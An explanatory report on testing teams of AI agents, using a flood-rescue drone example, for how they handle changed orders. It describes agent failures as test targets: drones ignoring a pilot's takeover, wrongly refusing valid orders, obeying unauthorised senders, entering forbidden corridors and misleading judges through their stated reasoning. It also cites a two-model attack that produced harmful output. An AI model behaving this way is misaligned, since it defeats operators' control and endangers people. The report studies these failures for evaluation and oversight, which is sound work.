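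A test that sends a command at only one fixed moment can easily miss a failure that depends on timing. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue drone system that their group has built over eight years. In one set of simulations, a pilot tried to take control during takeoff. The drone always ignored the command in the first second, ignored it in 65 per cent of runs between one and five seconds, and never ignored it after that. The drone starts takeoff in one flight mode and then switches to another, and the command worked only after the switch.

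For each agent, the testers need at least the following records.

| Record | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to adoption | Minutes from the change until the agent begins several actions in a row that fit the new aim |
| Obsolete work before receipt | Minutes spent on the old aim before the order arrived |
| Obsolete work after receipt | Minutes spent on the old aim after the order arrived |
| Broken retained constraints | Entries into the helicopter corridor, and attempts that a safety program blocked |
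| Needless questions | Questions where every possible answer would have led to the same action |
| Wrong refusals | Valid, safe orders that the agent did not carry out |
| Wrong obedience | Orders that it carried out although the sender had no authority or the order broke a fixed limit |

Testers should report wrong refusals alongside wrong obedience, because a team that refused everything would never obey a bad order. They should also report how many agents adopted the order, along with the average time to adoption. If A adopts it after one minute, B after two, the ground robot after three and C never does, the average is two minutes only when C is left out, so the report should state that three of the four agents adopted the order.

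Checking only whether the mission succeeded would miss most of these faults. The team might finish the school on time even though A crossed the closed corridor and C spent ten minutes on obsolete work. Kim and colleagues also constructed three failed runs with the same number of completed tasks and acknowledgements, but one agent had ignored the order, another had never received it, and a third had tried to take a forbidden shortcut.

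A drone can complete its mission and still fail the test. If a pilot takes control in mid-flight and the drone continues along its planned route to the end, it has failed to defer to the pilot. Testers also can't rely on the software to report a fault, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that teams of language-model agents often complete a faulty run without producing any error message.

Testers therefore have to write down the right response before each run. Chambers and colleagues did this for Drone Response with a decision tree, which took about six hours to build and another hour or two to correct. It sorted runs into passes, failures and invalid tests, in which the planned situation never arose. For example, an order to leave a street is an invalid test if the drone has already finished the street. Three of the 11 distinct failures reported were mistakes in the tree, so the marking scheme needs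 checking too.

### Initiative or misreading?

An agent's behaviour sometimes doesn't show whether it has made a mistake. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes a system that reorders priorities as a battle develops. The system might do this because it has received new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the commander would see the same result either way.

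Suppose the commander says "Keep an eye on the school", and drone A abandons its street and flies to the school, where there are people at the windows. The drone may have seen them and gone to help, which would be disciplined initiative. Or it may have taken "keep an eye on" to mean "search first", in which case it would have gone even if the school had been empty.

Paired runs can separate these explanations. The testers restart the simulation from just before the drone left and change one thing. In a facts pair, the order stays the same, but there are people at the windows in one run and nobody in the other. In an intent pair, the windows stay empty, but the commander wants the school searched first in one run and only watched in the other, and words the order accordingly. A drone that understands both the order and its purpose should behave like this:

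| Order | People at the windows | Empty windows |
|---|---|---|
| "Search the school first" | Goes | Goes |
| "Keep an eye on the school" | Goes | Stays |

A drone that misreads the milder order goes to the school in all four runs. The mistake shows only when the drone is given the milder order and the windows are empty, so an exercise that always put people at the windows would never find it. The milder order also exposes a drone that follows orders but ignores new facts, because that drone stays in its street when there are people to help.

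Testers need to run more than one pair, because language models and simulated weather vary from run to run. Suppose they run 20 facts pairs under the milder order. Drone A goes to the school in both runs of ten pairs, stays in both runs of two, and goes only when there are people in the other eight. If the people made no difference, each of those eight pairs would be equally likely to show the drone going only when the school was empty. The chance of all eight having the same result would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8 per cent, so the drone almost certainly responds to the people. But it also goes to an empty school in half the pairs, so it often misreads the order.

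The method works only if nothing else changes. Replaying recorded camera images and messages can keep the surroundings constant until the drone acts differently, but after that the simulator has to generate new ones. Testers should also check that the simulator isn't leaking information. If they change the commander's order but deliver it to nobody, drone C should observe exactly what it did before. Kim and colleagues ran this check on their testbed and found no difference in what the agents observed.

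Testers can also keep the order fixed and vary what the agent remembers. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose this for office assistants in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*. For example, a software update that hardly affects an assistant with a new user could break the saved routines of one that has worked for the same person for months. For the flood team, testers would give the same new order to a drone that has just taken off and to one with 40 minutes of old orders in its memory. The design has no results from agents so far, but it would help to show whether old orders cause the failures.

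### From 216 cases to 18

Six kinds of change, three timings, three levels of clarity, two authority states and two radio states make

6 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 cases

With 20 runs of each, the testers need 4,320 runs. If a run lasts half an hour, that takes 90 days on one simulator working in real time. Chambers and colleagues ran 11,160 shorter tests in 248 hours on a single desktop computer, about 80 seconds per test. Tests of a team of language-model agents would probably take longer.

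Pairwise testing reduces the number of cases by including every pair of settings at least once, rather than every combination. For example, at least one case pairs a lifted limit with poor radio, and at least one pairs a change at minute 25 with a sender who has no authority. There are 18 ways to pair a kind of change with a timing, and each case covers only one of them, so a pairwise design needs at least 18 cases, which is the number used here. Each cell gives the clarity of the change, whether the sender has authority, and the state of the radio.

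| Change | Minute 3 | Minute 12 | Minute 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objective | Clear, yes, good | Vague, no, poor | Unannounced, yes, poor |
| New priorities | Vague, yes, poor | Unannounced, no, good | Clear, yes, good |
| Added limit | Unannounced, no, poor | Clear, yes, good | Vague, yes, poor |
| Lifted limit | Clear, no, poor | Unannounced, yes, good | Vague, no, good |
| New facts | Vague, yes, good | Clear, no, good | Unannounced, yes, poor |
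| New commander | Unannounced, yes, good | Vague, yes, poor | Clear, no, poor |

Some cells are hard to turn into a realistic scenario. For example, an unannounced change of priorities from somebody without authority could be a police officer who keeps opening camera views of one street, which the team should ignore. If a cell makes no sense for a team, the testers have to replace it and check the pairs again. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* notes that compact designs are harder to construct under realistic restrictions like these.

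The 18 cases can miss faults that need three conditions at once. The takeover fault in Drone Response, for example, needed a takeoff, a command to hand over control and a short delay. No case in the table above combines a lifted limit, a vague message and a poor radio, which may be the most likely way for a drone to enter the corridor by mistake. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 54 cases. A sensible compromise is to run the 18 after every software update, add the most dangerous combinations by hand, and run all 216 before anybody flies.

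### What a clean record proves

If a team fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after 300 clean runs, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a team completes 300 test runs without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The limit is roughly 3/*n* for *n* clean runs, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Even 1 per cent may be too high for the corridor, since a team with a 1 per cent chance of entering it by mistake on each mission has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 missions.

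Much less is learned if the runs resemble one another. Suppose the 300 runs are really 30 scenarios, each repeated ten times with different random numbers. If the outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the runs are worth only

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent ones

and the limit rises to about 5 per cent. If all ten repeats always end the same way, the team has really had only 30 tests, and the limit is nearly 10 per cent.

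The limit also applies only to the mix of cases tested. Suppose the team always fails in one of the 216 cases and never in the others. If the testers draw 300 cases at random, they have a one in four chance of never drawing the failing case, whereas running every case once would be certain to find it.

Testers who look for the team's weakest case can overestimate how often it fails. Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per cent in all 18 pairwise cases, and each gets 20 runs. There is a 55 per cent chance that at least one case will fail five or more times, giving it a measured failure rate at least two and a half times the true one. Testers can correct for this by testing the suspect case again with new runs.

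*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a finding of this kind can disappear. Xu and colleagues split 80 customer-service tasks into two halves and used one half to choose the best of three ways of organising an agent. The winner led the basic version by 3.75 percentage points on that half but had no lead on the other 40 tasks. With so few tasks, the result doesn't prove that the two versions are equally good. Xu and colleagues also point out that repeating the same tasks with new random numbers is no substitute for testing on new tasks.

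### Searching for failures automatically

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for them, but the learner controls the surroundings instead of the drones. In the flooded town it could decide when a message gets lost, when the wind rises and where people appear. Slightly simplified, its reward is

R (if the team fails) − d (if it doesn't) + the sum of log P(event)

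where *R* is a bonus for finding a failure, *d* is how far the team was from failing (for instance, the closest a drone came to the corridor), and P is the probability of each event that the learner chose. The *d* term lets it learn from near misses. The log term steers it towards failures that could plausibly happen. Suppose one failure needs three lost messages in a row, each with a probability of 0.2, and another needs a single late message with a probability of 0.05. The lost messages have a combined probability of 0.008, so the learner would prefer the late one. Without this term it could always produce a disaster, just as an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane.

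In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to a warning, so the pilot was below the other plane when starting to climb. A drone team could fail similarly if a commander's order is no longer right by the time an agent carries it out.

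The 18 per cent doesn't measure how often collisions would normally happen, because the encounters were likely to be dangerous from the start and the program was searching for collisions. The other 82 encounters may not be safe, since Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a collision was impossible in them or the search had missed it.

They also developed a version that runs an old and a new system side by side to find cases where only the new one fails, which would suit a drone team after a software update. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) aims to make this kind of search more efficient with a model that predicts test results and improves as real results come in.

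The method needs a probability for every event it controls. Engineers can measure how often a radio loses messages, but nobody has good figures for how often commanders change their minds or how they word the change.

### Who plays the commander?

A human commander can't take part in thousands of test runs, so testers may use a language model instead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 airline and shop tasks. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. More capable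 models were not reliably more realistic.

The error doesn't always run in that direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Testers therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. Checks on the simulator can also miss its bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tried four sets of checks on a simulated user altered to favour one agent, and all four missed the bias, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

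A simulated commander with these habits would probably say, "Please search the school first, then return to the streets, and stay out of the corridor," whereas a real one would say a few words and turn to someone else. Fixed wording from recordings of real exercises is therefore safer for paired runs. A language model can vary the wording in the remaining runs, but preferably not the same model that controls the drones. Two copies of one model may interpret a vague order the same way, which would hide the ambiguity. Human commanders should then take a sample of the same cases to show how inaccurate the simulated results are.

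### Naming the failure

When a run fails, the testers need to identify the type of failure. The best-known list for teams of language-model agents is MAST, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). It has 14 failure types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Four of the types, as listed in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), fit the flood team well.

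| Type in MAST | In the flooded town |
|---|---|
| Fail to ask for clarification | A guesses that "prioritise" means "search nothing else" |
| Information withholding | A adopts the new order and never tells C |
| Ignored other agent's input | B heads for a street that the ground robot has reported flooded |
| Incorrect verification | The ground robot confirms that the whole team has the order without checking C |

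MAST has no failure type for obeying somebody without authority, probably because it comes from teams doing coding, maths and general tasks. A flood team's testers would have to add one. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) points out that a list of types also doesn't measure anything, and offers its own measures, including how quickly a constraint gets lost as agents pass a message along. If each agent relaying the order has a 90 per cent chance of including the corridor limit, the limit survives three relays only 73 per cent of the time.

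The list can still help testers decide which failures to look for. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched failures in teams of forecasting agents to MAST's types and concluded that a team's likely failures may be predictable from its design. In one case, agents that criticised one another's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. A flood team that settles disagreements by discussion should therefore be tested in a scenario where only one drone can see the people on the roof.

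Language models can sort failures quickly, but those used as judges in *MAESTRO* disagreed about the causes of the same failures. An agent's written reasoning can also easily mislead them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites an experiment in which changing that reasoning, while keeping the agent's actions the same, raised judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. The positions, messages and times in the drones' logs are better evidence than the agents' explanations.

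### Unfamiliar teammates

Agents that have always worked together may depend on one another's habits. If B has always repeated every order to C, nobody will discover that A doesn't repeat them. Researchers call cooperation without prior coordination ad hoc teamwork, and agents will need it in a real flood when another service lends its drones. Kim and colleagues let agents join and leave during a mission, but all of them had set roles and tasks from the start.

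Testers could repeat the 18 cases with a different drone in B's place, such as one that runs older software or relays orders by another procedure. The most revealing substitute may be a scripted drone that acknowledges every order but follows none, because it shows whether anyone checks what a teammate is doing. If the team's results are much worse with the substitute, its earlier scores depended on familiar partners.

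### From the simulator to the field

Testing should move gradually from simulation to real aircraft. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) presents a three-level method for this, which the researchers began developing after one of their own drones left its permitted area during a test flight and climbed to 734 feet, where the legal limit was 400. The pilot had made several mistakes, such as leaving the throttle in the wrong position. The first level uses simulated people and simulated drones, which allows a huge number of tests. In the second, real people operate simulated drones in a small selection of those tests, which shows whether they understand what the drones are doing. Tests that pass go through a safety review before they are repeated with real drones outdoors, where there is sun glare and a mistake can hurt somebody. For the flood team, it would be worth adding a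 bench test before the flights, with the real radios and onboard computers but no propellers.

The Drone Response tests show why this last level is necessary. Chambers and colleagues tried to reproduce six of the simulated faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and flying on, and nearly crashed before the pilot saved it. The two faults that did not recur both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary the drone must not cross, which the simulator had apparently modelled badly. The helicopter corridor, the flood team's most important limit, is the same kind of boundary, so the team's simulated results are least trustworthy there.

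Those flights repeated only faults that the simulator had already found, so they could reveal its false alarms but were not designed to find faults it had missed. A field programme should also repeat some cases that the team passed in simulation. The testers can mark out a "corridor" in empty airspace and give each drone a safety pilot who can take over. This allows few runs, and even 20 missions without a failure would leave a failure rate of up to 14 per cent plausible. The flights are more useful for checking the simulator, which testers can do by comparing each agent's records in the air with its records from the same simulated case.

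## What can test results establish about a team in the field?

Suppose the flood team completes 300 simulated missions without entering the helicopter corridor. Before a rescue service relies on that record, someone has to explain why it should hold in a real flood, with a tired commander, a weak radio link and perhaps a drone on loan from another service. Engineers organise this explanation as an assurance case, which has three parts. The claim is what must be true for the team to be acceptable, for example "When the commander changes the aim, no drone enters the corridor." The evidence is the record of 300 missions. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as why the simulator's radio failures resemble real ones and why the software used in the field will behave like the version that was tested.

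Ulysse Richard and colleagues think the weakest part of testing AI agents is the argument that test results predict behaviour in the field. For their August 2026 review, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, they collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by US, UK and NATO organisations, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. A team could therefore pass every required test without giving anyone good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

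| Assumption | Why agents weaken it | In the flooded town |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents make up their actions as they go, and similar actions can carry very different risks | Two changes of route, one along an empty street and one across the corridor |
| Testers know what inputs the system will get | Agents choose which sources to consult | Drone A starts reading the boats' messages |
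| The set of connected systems is fixed | Tools and agents can join after the tests | Another service lends a drone |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow | One order produces two different search plans |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system | Memory changes behaviour while the software stays the same | A has 40 minutes of old orders in memory |
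| The objective stays fixed during the test | Agents reorder priorities | A moves the school up its list unprompted |
| Parts behave in a team much as they did alone | One agent's output is another's input | C acts on A's summary of an order |
| A person can supervise and step in | Agents act quickly and are hard to predict | Route changes arrive faster than the commander can read them |

Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from how agents work and how the documents describe the tests. They didn't test a fielded system, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

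### When the objective moves

When a system reorders its priorities, the commander may be unable to tell whether it responded to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. This problem is worse in the review's scenario, where the system coordinates three levels of command. A change at one level gives the levels below it new tasks, so a misreading reaches them as a normal order. In the flooded town, a regional planning program might wrongly put the hospital first. A, B and C would promptly adopt the new aim, and their test records would look perfect because the program one level up made the mistake.

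Testers can use paired runs to separate the two causes in a simulator, but they can't rerun a real flood. For systems in service, Richard and colleagues divide the problem into three claims that testers could support separately: that they can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, find its cause, and correct it in time.

Finding the cause of an agent's behaviour is difficult because a log shows which messages and memories the agent used, but not which of them changed what it did. Investigators can replay the mission with recorded responses, then alter one item in the agent's memory at a time. If the drone goes back to its street once "Prioritise the school" is removed, that order was probably the cause. This works only if the software recorded the source of each memory when storing it, which few deployed systems seem to do.

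Correcting the behaviour can be just as hard. An agent may keep both an old fact and its replacement, with no way to tell which is authoritative. Once other agents have summarised and copied a withdrawn order, deleting the original does not remove the copies.

### When sound parts make a bad plan

In another scenario, a planning system assigns supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate subagents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans disagree about where the forces will be and when. Testing each subagent alone would never reveal this conflict, because it arises only when the system combines the plans. Human staff officers could have noticed it while talking to one another, but the software has replaced those conversations.

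Testing the whole team is necessary, but the results can be hard to interpret. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the effects reported for seven were smaller than the variation between identical runs. Testers therefore need to measure that variation before they can say one design is better than another.

The review also cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker used two language models together. Each model alone complied with fewer than 3 per cent of harmful requests, but the combination produced unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that testing each model separately can't establish that a team is safe. The 43 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a cooperative team would fail, because the attacker chose the combination to cause harm.

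For this reason, the review supports reopening the assurance case whenever the team's membership or structure changes. This is hard to do during a flood, because nobody will repeat 216 test cases when a borrowed drone joins at minute 20. The commander could instead assign the new drone its own street and use only the tested drones as relays. The team would lose some flexibility, but most of its test evidence would still apply.

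### When approval becomes routine

The review offers the least help with the last of the eight assumptions, human supervision. In the review's scenario, software continually proposes moving military units between tasks. The number of proposals depends on how fast the software produces them, not on how many officers are available to check them, and officers have the least time for each proposal when the fighting is most intense.

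A high approval rate is poor evidence of supervision, because it can mean that the proposals are good or that officers have stopped reading them. If two of 100 proposals are dangerous, an officer who checks everything approves 98 and one who checks nothing approves 100. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Testers could also insert proposals they know are bad and count how many the officer catches.

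Research cited in the review suggests the problem may grow as the software improves. More automation usually helps with routine work and often lowers workload, but it leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails.

The review does not assess how to prove that supervision works. Proving this would take experiments with people and a measured baseline of the system's performance, since nobody can judge whether an officer trusts a system too much without knowing how often it is right. Trials of operators' workload supply part of this evidence, but not the baseline. Richard and colleagues conclude that, until such evidence exists, a promise of human oversight rests on the operator being present.

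### Claims that tests can support

No current method can support a claim as broad as "The team follows the commander's intent." The review sets out ten narrower claims and argues that several could be supported if the methods mature. One is that the team is fit for a stated role under stated conditions. Makers of driverless cars already state the roads, weather and speeds for which they have designed a car. For the flood team, the conditions might be one commander, up to four agents, winds below 30 kilometres an hour and missions of under an hour. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road, partly because an enemy will try to push the system outside the stated conditions.

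Testers can also support claims about how an agent reached its result and how much its behaviour varies between runs. If nobody can guarantee a behaviour, testers can state a probability, such as "A relays a new order within one minute in at least 95 per cent of missions."

The strongest protection for the corridor is a runtime constraint, a rule that a separate program enforces while the team is working. The program checks each action an agent proposes and blocks any that would break the rule. Developers can check the rule itself mathematically before the mission, so only the quick check of each action remains during it. Because the program runs on every flight, it protects the corridor even in situations the tests never covered.

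A program that keeps drones out of a helicopter corridor depends on accurate facts. Suppose a drone flies at 12 metres a second, the program checks its position once a second, braking takes 20 metres, and the position can be wrong by 10 metres. The program has to intervene 12 + 20 + 10 = 42 metres before the corridor. If the helicopter controller moves the corridor and drone C misses the message, the program on C will keep it out of the old corridor but not the new one.

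Many of the commander's wishes also can't be written as runtime constraints. A program can check whether a flight path crosses a line, but not whether the flight serves the purpose of finding trapped people. Runtime constraints are therefore much better suited to retained constraints than to objectives, and a team could obey every runtime constraint while pursuing the wrong aim.

### Evidence with an expiry date

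Some evidence can come only from real use, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding a system as a decision that somebody has to make repeatedly. The flood team might first search an empty town with safety pilots standing by, then join a real search in a minor role, and only later take over a whole district. Before each new stage, the rescue service would compare the team's behaviour with the test record.

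Engineers can monitor the team by keeping a frozen copy of it from when it passed its tests and occasionally feeding the copy the same messages and images that the working team received. If the copy goes to the school and the working team doesn't, something the team has accumulated in service may have changed its behaviour. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour is less reliable for this, because the baseline can shift with a slow decline and never trigger an alarm.

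The evidence also needs an expiry date or, better, a list of events that would make it invalid, with a named person responsible for acting when one occurs. Other industries offer models. Aviation and nuclear power have procedures for renewing approval, and the US regulator of medical devices can approve a defined range of future changes in advance. For the flood team, the list might look like this.

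| Event | Evidence that expires | What the team may do until retested |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model | Results on interpreting orders | Act only on orders the commander has confirmed on screen |
| A borrowed drone joins | Results on relaying orders | Use the newcomer for a separate street |
| One agent's behaviour departs from the frozen copy's | Results for that agent | Continue without it, or restore its tested state |
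| A year passes | Results of the field flights | Fly with safety pilots |

### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the Pentagon can waive this requirement.

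Two provisions of the policy are directly relevant to changing intent. The first requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. The second requires a system to be retested if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It is unclear whether a memory full of old orders would count as such a change.

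The Directive also has gaps. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes a hypothetical swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The commander approved an attack only on the formation, and the Directive doesn't settle whether the drones may attack the tanks one by one. It is also unclear how the Directive classifies AI agents that plan and advise without firing anything, and it doesn't cover unarmed platforms.

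The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days (by early September) and to review it every year. No new text seems to be public. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security and for a dedicated test range.

Britain's counterpart, JSP 936 (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, 2024), applies to AI throughout its armed forces, whether or not weapons are involved. NATO has had six principles for the responsible use of AI since 2021. Under one, systems should have well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout their lives, which is close to the idea of declared mission conditions. Under another, people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are general and don't specify how much evidence is enough. Coalitions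 make that harder to settle. Richard and colleagues point out that when a national system joins a coalition's network, the certified list of connected systems and the record of what each country is responsible for are immediately out of date.

### Speed against oversight

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. These would supply evidence for an assurance case, but the case would also need specific claims, such as how often the options may fail to match a commander's intent, and an argument that the test results will hold in a real operation.

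On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Hegseth argued that Ukraine showed the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A preparatory team, Project Agincourt, is to bring operators and companies together in rapid cycles of improvement. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October, according to a memo of 30 November (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

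The case for fielding new systems quickly is serious. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology, and the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Soldiers waiting for a better drone have to fight with a worse one, and an enemy's new jammer can make last year's test results irrelevant anyway.

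Critics doubt that oversight will keep pace. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Senator Gallego's office published questions asking Hegseth how the updated Directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and a provision recorded by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. Critics also have some evidence from current practice. According to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects did not always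 closely follow the department's own guidelines.

Rapid development conflicts most directly with testing when software updates make earlier test results out of date. The full set of simulated cases for the flood team would take 90 days on one simulator. If the software changed every two weeks, the testers would need seven simulators running constantly to repeat all the cases before the next update. This is affordable because computers are cheap compared with aircraft. Field flights and tests with human commanders are much harder to speed up, and developers in a hurry will be tempted to skip them. A reasonable compromise is to release updates quickly for parts of the system whose faults a runtime constraint can contain, but delay changes to how the team interprets orders until people have tested them.

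### What binds a civilian rescue service

None of these military rules would apply to a fire service that bought the flood team. Aviation law would, but it mainly protects other aircraft and people on the ground. Under the standard US rules, a pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time, though public agencies can fly under a separate authorisation. The European Union's AI Act classes software that dispatches emergency services, or sets priorities for dispatching them, as high-risk, and requires testing and human oversight for it. A team that decided where to send the boats might count as high-risk, while one that only filmed the streets probably wouldn't.

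No civilian rule seems to require evidence that a drone team will follow a changed order or keep to an earlier limit. A rescue service that wants such evidence will probably have to demand it in the purchase contract, along with the right to repeat the tests after each update.
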